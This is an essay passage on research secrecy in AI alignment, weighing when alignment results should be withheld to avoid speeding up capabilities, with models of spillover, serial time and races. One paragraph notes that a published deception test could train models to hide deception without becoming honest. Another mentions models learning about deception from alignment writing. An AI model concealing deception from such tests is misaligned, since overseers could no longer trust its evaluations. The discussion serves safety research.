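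Chan also thought, contrary to Leake, that alignment researchers need outside ideas more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether it predicts text better. An alignment researcher with a theory of how an AI might deceive its trainers often has no comparable test, and so depends more on other researchers to notice mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar concern that safety research may be harder to accelerate with AI than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If so, secrecy keeps other researchers from catching mistakes that alignment researchers have few other ways to find.

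Alignment researchers may not have to publish everything for outsiders to check their work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment with drug development, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Under its norms, researchers can withhold details that are dangerous or trade secrets, but should provide the most evidence for claims that will inform decisions about deploying or governing AI. This lets outsiders check some claims, but they can't build on a method they haven't seen.

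Gao also worried that people who are afraid to say things might become afraid to think about capabilities at all, even though understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI is very useful for alignment. MIRI had noticed the same fear among its staff and tried to relieve it with closed discussions. That may work for people who are invited, but it doesn't help an independent researcher who follows Leake's advice and keeps an idea entirely private.

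Leake could reply that little of this matters if current alignment research is useless. Christiano and Chan suspected that the belief that it is useless underlies much of the worry about spillover. If alignment research doesn't make AI safer, even a tiny spillover makes it harmful. But then the main objection is that the research doesn't work, which keeping it secret wouldn't address. In that case, researchers should stop doing it or do something better.

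### The cost of individual withdrawal

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) extends the criticism from single results to the alignment community's habits. It distinguishes laws and agreements between companies, which slow down whole organisations, from "individual withdrawal", in which worried people refuse to work on AI or to publish alignment research. Individual withdrawal removes only the people who take the danger seriously, while a law can also bind those who think it is imaginary.

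The author expects withholding research to cause only a minor delay and to do large damage to alignment research. Researchers talk less freely and avoid promising topics, since anyone working out how to align a general intelligence will probably learn something about how to build one. They also lose touch with the people who build frontier systems. One commenter on Leake's post added that academics have been important in winning support for AI policy and are much harder to recruit to a field that publishes nothing. Another asked how newcomers could establish themselves as researchers without public work.

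Isolation is especially harmful if many developers have to use the results. Gleave argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that frontier developers now span several countries and that the world is only as safe as its least safe model. He wants safety techniques that give any company adopting them a competitive advantage. Such techniques would have commercial spillover almost by definition, and Leake would presumably want to keep them private.

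*I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes someone who had worked at MIRI and came to regret its caution. MIRI had feared that if its staff discussed their work even with other alignment researchers, their way of thinking would eventually reach OpenAI and speed up capabilities. The person quoted says that MIRI lacked the evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

The post's weakness is that its author never estimates how much withdrawal would delay AI, yet maintains that it isn't worthwhile on almost any view. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, commented that this depends on the case. Some actions greatly improve safety and barely speed AI up, while others speed it up a lot with almost no benefit. The author wanted most people to stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes replied that people who ignore timelines can't tell these cases apart.

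Byrnes gave an example in which he thinks withholding is clearly right. A researcher has an idea about how intelligence works, and if it's true, people will have to discover it to build AGI. The researcher can keep working on it privately and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. The alignment community loses little if the idea is false. If it's true, capabilities researchers don't get it early, though other alignment researchers also lose a head start they could have used to prepare. Byrnes publishes some of his ideas and withholds others. He finds the decisions stressful and never knows whether he has made the right ones, but prefers them to a blanket policy.

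## The case for selective sharing

Byrnes decides whether to share each idea case by case, and other alignment researchers have tried to turn this practice into rules. They agree with Leake that some alignment results would speed up capabilities, and with her critics that most would not. They would publish most results and withhold the few dangerous ones, so they need a way to tell which results are dangerous.

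### Wentworth's "nobody cares" model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, accepts much of Leake's premise. He thinks the hard part of alignment is understanding intelligence and agency, and that this understanding naturally suggests ways to make AI more capable. Yet he thinks most theorists can publish freely, because almost nobody will use what they write. He estimates that the median paper gets about zero citations, excluding self-citations, and believes that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it.

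In his terms, an idea normally has a reproduction rate below one, meaning each person who takes it up passes it to fewer than one other person on average. If 20 people pick up an idea from a post and the rate is 0.5, they pass it to ten more, those ten pass it to five, and the idea stops spreading after reaching about 40 people. At a rate of 1.1, it would keep spreading until it ran out of people to reach.

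Like Gao and Chan, Wentworth thinks capabilities researchers have good reason to ignore untested ideas. Even a good idea takes months to turn into a working system, and often needs further insights or components that don't exist yet. This gap between theory and practice slows anyone who tries to apply an idea and discourages most people from trying. A striking demonstration changes their minds because it proves that someone has already done the hard part, and a famous author's name can also persuade them.

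Wentworth concludes that theorists needn't worry much about privacy as long as they publish no striking demonstrations, have little reputation outside alignment, and aren't working on anything that would directly and immediately advance capabilities a lot. If a result would do that, a small audience wouldn't protect it, since one reader could build the demonstration that makes it famous. Wentworth would not publish such a result and might not tell anyone. Even then he would rarely worry about spies, who would presumably keep a stolen secret to themselves. He would take precautions against them only if someone was likely to be watching and the result offered a very large gain with little further work.

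Wentworth expects most secrecy to be temporary, lasting until the researcher has tried the idea on some limited problem. This is more practical than MIRI's proposal to wait, because an experiment can answer the question when time alone may not. But the experiment may also produce the striking demonstration. One reader asked about a method that lets a neural network recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data. Should the inventor run a large image-recognition test to see whether it works, and then tell no one? If the test succeeded and the method also improved capabilities, Wentworth's rule would seem to require secrecy, leaving the inventor with a safety tool that nobody else could use.

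Wentworth also accepts an excuse that Leake rejects. If people have already discussed an idea in public and it hasn't caught on, he thinks it is probably fine to mention it again, because that shows it doesn't spread easily. He makes an exception for people with a very large following.

Case-by-case judgement has a weakness when several people have the same idea, because the first to publish decides for everyone. If ten researchers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous idea to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes it. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Wentworth replies that an idea many people already have probably can't stay secret for long.

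Obscurity is also hard to keep. When a theorist becomes famous or releases an impressive demonstration, new readers go back to their old posts. Wentworth says that anyone who relies on being ignored has to commit to staying uninteresting until they are confident that their earlier work is harmless. He expects this to matter rarely, since most early theory turns out to be unimportant for capabilities. But the people who would have to keep the commitment are then those whose work turned out to matter most, and they have the most to gain from breaking it.

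### Pioneers and other careful readers

Byrnes objected that Wentworth was thinking about the wrong readers. Byrnes worries about pioneers, the few people working on the next big idea long before it arrives, and doesn't much care about the many machine-learning practitioners who follow whatever is popular. He compares a pioneer to someone who wants to build the first rocket while everybody else is excited about faster trains. If the rocket needs better heat-resistant tiles, its designer will search the obscure literature on tiles and won't need a demonstration to see the value of a good paper.

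Byrnes's ideal is for an alignment researcher to work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything on that path, even if it has no immediate use. He admits that the first step is difficult. A researcher who hasn't completed it can only guess what to withhold.

Wentworth was largely persuaded. Very few people do technical work on abstraction, so a pioneer looking for such work could plausibly find his, and could probably recognise a useful theory after studying it for a few days. He had hoped that anyone who looked that closely would also find a lot of material about alignment and take the danger seriously. Byrnes doubted this, because he extracts insights from Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker while ignoring what they say about alignment, and he expects other people to read him the same way.

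If Byrnes is right, the size of the capabilities community is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is to publish. A paper that thousands of practitioners ignore can still do harm if three pioneers read it, and those three might be present in a much smaller field too. Withholding would then be useful for a narrow class of deep theoretical results, but almost pointless for the routine improvements that most capabilities researchers want.

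AI systems are also careful readers. One commenter pointed out that a model has time to read everything people write, so obscurity can't keep a post out of its training data. The commenter thought this was mostly good, because alignment writing may make models better at alignment research, though it may also teach them about deception. Another thought it hardly mattered, since an AI able to take over the world could come up with the ideas itself. Neither commenter addresses the case of a capabilities researcher who asks an AI agent to search the obscure literature and test whatever looks promising. Cheap agents weaken both protections Wentworth relies on, because they make theories easier to find and easier to try.

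### When the danger becomes visible too late

Another commenter accepted that any single piece of theory is probably harmless, but thought Wentworth's rule would fail as results accumulated. A researcher would publish a series of harmless-looking results until a new insight combined with them into an obvious advance in capabilities. The researcher would then stop publishing, but 95% of what people need would already be public, and anybody might supply the rest.

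Wentworth answered that people rarely finish other people's work. If a software library is 95% complete, most programmers who want what it does will start from scratch. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind an advance shortens the time before an outsider implements it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them without a striking demonstration shortens it by perhaps 20%.

Wentworth's guesses support his critic more than he suggests. If outsiders would otherwise need ten years, publishing 95% of the insights brings the advance forward by one year, and publishing the rest brings it forward by another. By the time the researcher sees the danger, publication has already done half the harm it can do. But most published theory doesn't contain 95% of the insights behind any advance, and Wentworth's percentages apply only when the insights turn out to be real.

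He also conceded that alignment theory is most likely to advance capabilities if it is correct and important, which is when it is most likely to help alignment too. A researcher who follows his rule will therefore tend to regret publishing in exactly the cases where the research might have succeeded.

### Whether obscure work can help alignment

A third critic called the model self-defeating because it relies on research getting no attention, and nobody will use research to align an AI if nobody cares about it. Research also needs attention so that other alignment researchers can build on it, the many people the field needs from ordinary computer science can find it, and talented people can get the recognition they want. The critic accepted that their own theoretical work might speed up capabilities, but thought AI built on theory had a better chance of going well than AI built by trial and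 error, even if it arrived sooner.

Wentworth replied that research can reach the right people without becoming popular. Someone who thinks hard about alignment will discover that certain questions are central and look for work on them. Capabilities researchers are less likely to ask those questions. He agreed that some later stages would need a large community, but thought its members would mostly need tools, such as software for examining a network, and not much of the theory behind them.

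This reply is hard to reconcile with what Wentworth conceded to Byrnes. Alignment researchers can find an obscure paper because they know what to look for, but pioneers know what to look for too. The paper would help only alignment researchers if pioneers were looking for something else. That may be true of research on what goals to give an AI, but Wentworth expected a pioneer to look for work on abstraction. The large, mostly harmless part of the capabilities community would miss an obscure paper on that kind of theory, while the people who could use it would find it.

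### Hobbhahn and Chan's publication criteria

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan offer more detailed advice for one field in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out exactly how a neural network computes its answers. Hobbhahn and Chan think there is no general answer to whether such research should be published. The decision depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. This comparison can be made into a formal rule.

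Advocates of selective sharing sort results by type. Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new designs or training methods. Techniques for detecting something inside a network carry less risk. The safest results add evidence for a known finding, such as another circuit (a group of connected parts that performs some task) of a familiar kind.

Researchers also have to choose an audience. Hobbhahn and Chan list four, each larger and harder to reach than the one before:

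- a private document for a small circle of trusted people
- a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment
- a paper on a public preprint server, which academics require before they take work seriously
- a conference paper, which reaches the widest and most mixed readership

They argue that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small number of researchers working on similar topics. Sharing a risky result only in a private document can therefore preserve much of its value, while safe results can be presented at conferences. The choice of venue doesn't reliably limit who sees a result, because a popular post can reach people beyond its usual readers. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its examples, spread widely among academics after a series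 of posts on Twitter.

The two add that a few results may do most of the harm, so five harmless minor publications are weak evidence about the risk of a major one. They advise caution by default and suggest that researchers who are unsure ask someone more senior. Beginners working without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

Hobbhahn and Chan also want to keep some tests in reserve, for a reason other than spillover. If researchers publish a good test for deception, companies may train their models to pass it, and the models may learn to hide the kinds of deception it detects without becoming honest. This complicates Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking, which puts detection techniques among the safer results, because a test for deception may be worth withholding even if it does nothing for capabilities.

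Some of the researchers consulted thought the debate should be about which projects to pursue, not whether to publish the results. Nanda believed that most research that would do harm if published isn't worth doing, and that people should choose better projects. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, largely agreed. He added that many methods make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, so there is especially good reason to publish them. But to choose better projects, researchers have to predict the results before they start, and even finished results are difficult to judge.

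### Conjecture's three tiers

These criteria help one researcher with one result, but an organisation also has to decide who may know about the result in the meantime. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed public attempt to set rules for this. Some of the company's staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where they had found it difficult to contain dangerous ideas in a public community. The policy uses "infohazard" to mean exfohazard, and it covers only information that could speed up AGI.

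| Tier | Who may know | What it takes to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Every project member agrees to publish, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and nobody can reverse it |

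At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, is the coordinator and has access to everything. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. To let another person in, a member asks the project leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy settles disputes and has a final veto. Staff share secrets aloud where possible, and anyone who leaks one on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job.

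The policy gives five examples of presumed infohazards. Three are obvious: code that trains networks faster, a technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two involve published methods. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture has used one to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in one. Like Leake, Conjecture fears that drawing attention to a neglected idea does harm.

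In practice, the tiers are less selective than they look. Conjecture makes a project secret by default if it could conceivably advance capabilities, which is close to MIRI's policy and far from Wentworth's. It also classifies whole projects, because single ideas are hard to keep track of, and accepts that it will hide more than necessary. If someone at a conference shares a brilliant idea related to a secret project, a Conjecture researcher is allowed to listen but not to reply, even if the two might never meet again. The policy does let staff freely discuss an idea that helps alignment and has only a small chance of helping capabilities.

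Readers found practical problems. One noticed that the unanimity rule makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it. If each member has a 95% chance of agreeing, a team of three will release a project 86% of the time, but a team of 15 only 46%. Another feared that a busy coordinator would delay projects by months. A third complained that the document describes a process but gives little help in judging whether an idea is dangerous. Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria could provide that help, though they were written for interpretability and still require a lot of judgement.

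### Networks and promises

Soares would prefer to share results across organisations. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he proposed a network of people who try to understand modern AI systems and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Members would share everything with one another but keep anything risky within the network. This would avoid much of the isolation that Leake's critics complain about, and a network of a few hundred people could include a large part of the alignment community.

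A group that shared research selectively would depend heavily on whom it admitted. Wentworth warns against assuming that people in one's own circle are safe to tell, because they are no better than outsiders at distinguishing dangerous programs from harmless ones. He does think they are less likely to publish a secret, since doing so would damage their reputations. Members might therefore keep their promise not to publish but misjudge their own work and break their promise not to advance capabilities.

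Others suggested building such a network through lists of trusted people, non-disclosure agreements, a forum off the public internet, or a version of LessWrong on which authors choose their readers. The person who proposed the LessWrong version couldn't really picture it working and, without a better option, mostly meant that results should stay within a single research group.

A simpler proposal, which needs no membership list, is that researchers shouldn't pass on an idea if the colleague who shared it considers it dangerous, even if they find the worry absurd. Alignment researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, they will eventually leak something dangerous, or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

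Taken literally, the norm would let a stranger forbid someone to mention birds by declaring the topic dangerous. Its author therefore added an exception that lets people discuss ideas they already knew or later discover independently. With this exception, telling people about an idea should, in theory, make them no more likely to spread it. But a hint can lead a listener to rediscover an idea and sincerely believe that the hint played no part.

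Under this norm, only the person who shared an idea has a say in whether others may repeat it. One critic called it a terrible policy, thinking that if Alice described her research, Bob could forbid anyone to repeat it because he considered it dangerous, even if he had nothing to do with the work. Leake pointed out the misreading, and the norm's author confirmed that she was right. The critic was then satisfied, but thought the norm added little to the ordinary rule against repeating what someone wouldn't want repeated. Its main advantage is that colleagues know the rule before they start talking. A reader also suggested that the obligation should expire, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later need only keep quiet for a week. That is fair in principle, but people are poor judges of what they would have discovered.

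None of these arrangements has clearly become standard. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* quotes Conjecture as saying that many people were "verbally supportive of the policy" but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. The undated *Information Hazard Policy* on Conjecture's website lists the coordinator's successors by job title, where the 2022 text used first names. Someone evidently revised it, but that doesn't show that staff still follow it in 2026. Anthropic has described a looser practice, in which it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. This is close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommend, except that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the capabilities it is assessing.

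## When relative speed matters more than absolute progress

A researcher judging a result that helps both alignment and capabilities research needs to know how much alignment progress offsets a given amount of capabilities progress. A commenter on Wentworth's post about privacy proposed a small model for working this out. In the model, only the relative speed of the two kinds of research matters, because halving the speed of both would lead to the same outcome, just later.

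### The threshold model

Suppose AI arrives once the world has accumulated *C* units of capabilities research, and is aligned only if the world has *A* units of alignment research by then. A new paper adds *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research. Everyone else will keep producing *R* units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research. The researcher has a good idea of *a*, *c* and *R*, but is very unsure about *A*, *C* or both.

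Without the paper, the world has RC units of alignment research when AI arrives. With the paper, other people have to produce only C − c units of capabilities, and they produce R(C − c) units of alignment in the meantime. Adding the paper's own contribution gives:

R(C − c) + a = RC + (a − Rc)

The total is higher than before if a/c is greater than R, which is the commenter's test. The paper can change the outcome only if A is close to RC. If alignment needs far more than RC, AI will be unaligned whatever one researcher publishes, and if it needs far less, AI will be aligned anyway.

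As an invented example, let a unit be a year's work by an average researcher in either field, and let there be ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, so that R is 0.1. If building AI takes 1,000 units of capabilities, the world will have 100 units of alignment when AI arrives. Suppose the world needs 101. A paper that adds two units of alignment and five of capabilities raises the total to 101.5, which is just enough. A paper that adds two units of alignment and 30 of capabilities lowers it to 99.

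The first paper helps even though it saves capabilities researchers more than twice as much work as it saves alignment researchers. A paper passes this test more easily when alignment researchers are more outnumbered, because bringing AI forward by one unit of capabilities then means losing less alignment work. Someone in the same discussion recalled that people conclude from this that almost any research that helps alignment somewhat is better than average, because much research, such as work on computer hardware, helps only capabilities.

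Wentworth objected that research can be better than average and still not be enough for anyone to survive. If alignment needed 500 units in the example, the first paper would raise the total only to 101.5. He suspected that a better version of the model existed but wasn't sure what it was.

One candidate test is whether the paper completes a larger fraction of the remaining alignment research than of the remaining capabilities research, which is true when a/c is greater than A/C. Before the paper, other people had to produce alignment and capabilities research in a ratio of at least A/C to finish alignment in time. Afterwards they need a ratio of at least (A − a)/(C − c), which is lower only if the paper passes the test. With A at 500 and C at 1,000, the first paper raises the required ratio to slightly above 0.5, so it fails this test even though it passes the commenter's.

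The right test depends on what the researcher is unsure about. Someone who knows how productive both fields are, but not how hard their problems are, should compare a/c with R. Someone who knows how hard the problems are, but not how much other people will produce, should compare a/c with A/C. The second test is stricter for a pessimist, who thinks alignment needs far more work than it is on course to get. To the pessimist, the paper matters only if alignment research somehow speeds up until it produces about half a unit for each unit of capabilities. In that future, adding five units of capabilities means losing 2.5 units of alignment research, and the paper supplies only two.

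The person who proposed the stricter test thought a paper had to pass it to do good on balance. If all research passed, alignment research would finish before capabilities research. But a lot of research is purely about capabilities and can't pass.

Both tests assume that research accumulates in interchangeable units, which the commenter who wrote down the model called dubious. The assumption might be roughly true if each result brought the goal closer by about the same amount regardless of what else people knew, or if there were several separate obstacles and solving one didn't help much with the others. But people in the discussion were still unsure what to picture when comparing a particular result's value to alignment with its value to capabilities.

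The comparison also depends on what counts as alignment. Another LessWrong writer scored research by a similar ratio and thought reinforcement learning from human feedback did badly. In this writer's view, the method helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but little with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The value of a for the same paper can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on what the A units are supposed to achieve.

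The model also depends on the ratio of alignment to capabilities research staying the same in the worlds where the paper matters. The commenter pointed out that an extreme pessimist might reject this assumption. Someone who thinks that only an unforeseeable rescue can save humanity should try to delay all research as long as possible, to leave more time for that rescue. On this view, calendar time is what matters, so a result that speeds up both fields is harmful even if it helps alignment far more than capabilities.

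### How much spillover would justify secrecy

The threshold model can also show when a whole community would benefit if it stopped publishing. The arithmetic here extends the model and doesn't come from anyone in the discussion.

Suppose that at present speeds alignment research would finish in T₁ years and capabilities research in T₂ years. Secrecy slows alignment by a fraction d and capabilities by a fraction e, so the finishing times become T₁/(1 − d) and T₂/(1 − e). Alignment then finishes first if T₁/T₂ is less than (1 − d)/(1 − e), whereas without secrecy T₁/T₂ has to be less than 1. Secrecy therefore helps alignment finish first only if e is greater than d.

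The value of e depends on how much of all capabilities progress is spillover. Let there be n alignment researchers for each capabilities researcher, and let each of them produce, as spillover, b times what a capabilities researcher produces. For each capabilities researcher, the world then gets 1 + bn units of capabilities progress, and perfect secrecy would reduce that to 1. The slowdown is:

e = bn/(1 + bn)

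Setting this greater than d and solving for b gives the break-even condition:

b > d/((1 − d)n)

| Slowdown of alignment (d) | b needed with 2 capabilities researchers per alignment researcher | With 10 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 50 |

If secrecy slows alignment by 10% and the capabilities community is ten times larger, complete secrecy is justified only when an alignment researcher advances capabilities slightly more by accident than a capabilities researcher does on purpose. If that community is 50 times larger, the alignment researcher has to advance them more than five times as much. Christiano's guess that b is about 0.1 would justify complete secrecy in only one of the table's fifteen cases. With Greenblatt's assumed slowdown of 50% and ratio of ten to one,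 b would have to be 10.

So, other things being equal, a larger capabilities community weakens the case for secrecy. Alignment researchers contribute a smaller share of that community's progress, so withholding their research slows it less. But b and n may not be independent. Leake could answer that each paper produces more spillover when more people read it, so b grows with the audience. If b grew in exact proportion, bn would stay constant and the condition would not depend on the capabilities community's size.

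If capabilities research would take 10 years without secrecy and alignment research 9.7, alignment succeeds with less than four months to spare. If there are also ten capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, secrecy slows alignment by 10%, and b is 0.5 (five times Christiano's guess), then secrecy delays AI until year 10.5 and alignment until almost year 10.8. Alignment now fails by more than three months, although AI arrives half a year later.

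If b is 2, secrecy delays AI to year 12, and alignment finishes more than a year earlier. But even in this favourable case, secrecy changes whether alignment finishes first only if alignment would otherwise have taken between 10 and 10.8 years. If alignment would have taken 12 years, secrecy only reduces how late it finishes from two years to 16 months.

Secrecy is rarely complete, and researchers can choose to withhold only some results. If secrecy removes a share s of the spillover, it helps only when b exceeds d/((s − d)n), and it can't help at all when s is no larger than d. Suppose secrecy removes half the spillover at a ratio of ten to one. If researchers hide everything and half of it gets out, alignment might still slow by 10%, and b would have to exceed 2.5%. If they withhold only the few results that account for half the spillover, and alignment slows by just 1%, b has to exceed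 only 0.2%.

### Work that more people cannot hurry

In 2022 Soares rejected the kind of trade the threshold model recommends. He kept hearing researchers say that their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more, and he thought most of them were doing net harm. He objected that alignment needs serial time, the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps takes no matter how many people work on it.

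In Soares's toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces. Four people can work on these in parallel, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

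The four long pieces of alignment work will take until year 25, so if AGI is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. Suppose a research programme completes all 900 parallel person-years at once but brings AGI two years closer. It has done 90% of the alignment work and shortened the remaining time by about 8%, so it easily passes both tests from Wentworth's thread. But AGI now arrives in year 24, a year before the long pieces are finished.

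Soares thought research was easier to do in parallel the closer it came to observing existing systems, because many people can observe at once. For example, if researchers had good tools for looking inside an AI, a very large team could divide up the work of figuring out what it was thinking. He thought research had to be done more serially when it first needed the right concepts. Einstein spent years rethinking physics to reach general relativity, and Soares doubted that a bigger team could have replaced those years. He added that in some fields, a generation grows up with slightly wrong ideas, learns enough from them to see the problem clearly, and then finds a better approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they will not fit into five years.

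The example gives reasons both for and against withholding. More people can make up for the parallel work lost to secrecy. Finishing the 900 person-years in 25 years takes 36 people, or 72 if secrecy halves their productivity. Recruits can't shorten the long pieces, so delaying AGI is worth losing a lot of parallel work. But secrecy can also slow the long pieces. If it slows them by 10%, they take 27.8 years, and secrecy has to delay AGI by almost two years just to keep up.

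Secrecy probably slows some kinds of serial work more than others. Someone who retreats for several years to rebuild a theory loses little by not publishing drafts. A field that progresses from one generation to the next loses much more, because students can't learn from or improve on ideas they have never seen. Soares described both kinds of work. His argument against publishing is therefore strongest for parallel work with a lot of spillover, and weaker for the theoretical work he most wanted people to do.

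He was therefore more positive about some work in agent foundations, even though it might advance capabilities, and hoped that a larger network of people would take it up without publishing anything especially likely to bring AGI closer. He also noted that unusual theory will probably not shorten the time to AGI, but may shorten it a lot if it does. Mainstream results are more likely to shorten it, but by less, because somebody else would often have had the same idea within months or a few years.

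One reader objected that all of his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster when more people join, as it has in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. The argument therefore depends on how much theory alignment needs. If a good practical craft is enough for the first human-level systems, and those systems can help align their successors, there may be no 25-year pieces. One reader who expected AI to improve fairly slowly thought this possible.

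Another reader asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, spillover to capabilities researchers brings AGI closer only if it shortens the longest chain of steps, rather than just saving them parallel work. The reader suspected that Soares saw few serial steps left in building AGI. Another objection was that people can't prioritize serial problems until they know which ones are serial, and they may learn this only by doing parallel research.

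### Early years and late years

Every year counts equally in Soares's chains, but Christiano's suggestion that early accelerations are partly self-correcting depends on later years being worth more to alignment researchers. In 2023 he expected the value of a year to keep rising as the danger came closer, partly because more people would work on safety. He guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller.

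Even when secrecy slows both fields equally, whether it helps can depend on which year of alignment research would be lost by publishing. Suppose AI is ten years away if alignment researchers withhold their results and nine years away if they publish, and that secrecy makes them 10% less productive. If each year of research at full productivity is worth one unit, the total is nine units either way. Now suppose the first eight years are worth one unit each and the last two are worth five each, for a total of 18. Secrecy reduces this to 16.2. If publishing removes one of the early years, 17 units remain, so publishing is better. If it removes one of the late years, only 13 remain, so secrecy is much better.

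Researchers would therefore need to know which period of AI development a result would shorten. Christiano thought that progress on obvious ideas that people can adopt quickly, such as chain-of-thought prompting, mostly moved improvements from later to sooner. If nobody has developed such an idea, somebody can do so almost at once when the stakes rise, which speeds up progress at the worst time. By this reasoning, withholding an easy improvement early on may gain a year when time matters less but lose part of a year when it matters more. Withholding something that would speed up the last stage itself is more valuable.

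By the same reasoning, Christiano thought faster progress had probably been good on balance until about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. But progress would have been slower from then on, because researchers would have used up the easy improvements and training runs would already have been large. People would also have had longer to respond. He thought it fairly likely that he would later judge faster progress in 2023 to have been good on balance too.

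Soares had already answered a version of this argument in an imagined conversation. A conscientious capabilities researcher tells him that once AGI is close, the best minds will turn to alignment, and will have a real system to study and plenty of money. Soares replies that this would add researchers but little time, perhaps a few years if humanity is lucky. He expects that several groups will reach the same point at about the same time, the important ideas will already be public, security will be poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it's safe to continue. Even if the extra researchers came, they could only help with work that can be done in parallel.

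Much of the disagreement is about how long the last stage will be. One reader of Soares's argument thought the most important quantity was the time between people roughly understanding what will become AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it was worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Another expected this time to be negative, because people would probably build superintelligence before they understood it. In that case there are no productive late years to protect, and alignment researchers have to rely on the early ones.

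### Limits on parallel research

Capabilities research also has steps that adding people can't speed up, and these may matter more as AI systems take over the work. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, makes this case in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He finds it implausible that, as standard growth models assume, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

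He proposes that research effort is limited either by the researchers and equipment or by the means of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls these means parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. One obstacle to parallelizing AI research is that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only advances such as faster chips make each run shorter. The other is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from each other's results.

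Trammell asks whether automated research would lead to an explosion of progress, and doesn't discuss withholding. But his model bears on the break-even condition, which treats spillover as extra research effort that always speeds up capabilities. If a company already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate, extra effort adds nothing. Withholding an ordinary result would then slow alignment without slowing capabilities. Withholding a result that shortened training runs or let more agents work together could still slow capabilities, because such a result would raise the limit on how fast research can go.

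Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit so far, so the condition may be a reasonable guide to the past. It will be a worse guide once companies can run very large numbers of AI researchers. Secrecy may then hurt alignment researchers more, since agents in separate organisations that can't read each other's results are likely to repeat each other's work.

Trammell's model also bears on how long Christiano's late years might last. If parallelization technology improves as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, automated research can accelerate as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, and in the slowest of his three cases automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case is realistic. One experiment he suggests is to give ever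 larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when extra agents stop helping.

### Races between AI developers

Most formal models of AI races are about rival developers, so their conclusions don't transfer directly to the contest between alignment and capabilities research. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between zero and one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that more safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. The fastest team wins, but if there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

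If two equally skilled teams both choose a safety level of 0.9, either can take the lead by dropping to 0.8, which gives the other a reason to drop to 0.7. They stop when a better chance of winning is no longer worth the added danger. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. These teams give up safety to go faster, whereas the alignment researchers in the threshold model aren't trying to build AI first, and they lose if anyone builds it before they finish.

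*Racing to the precipice* also finds, to its authors' surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can either race or pause, warns that players who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. Both findings concern information about rivals, so they don't justify withholding alignment research. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut safety, whereas an alignment result that lets the team achieve the same safety with less effort gives it less to gain by doing so.

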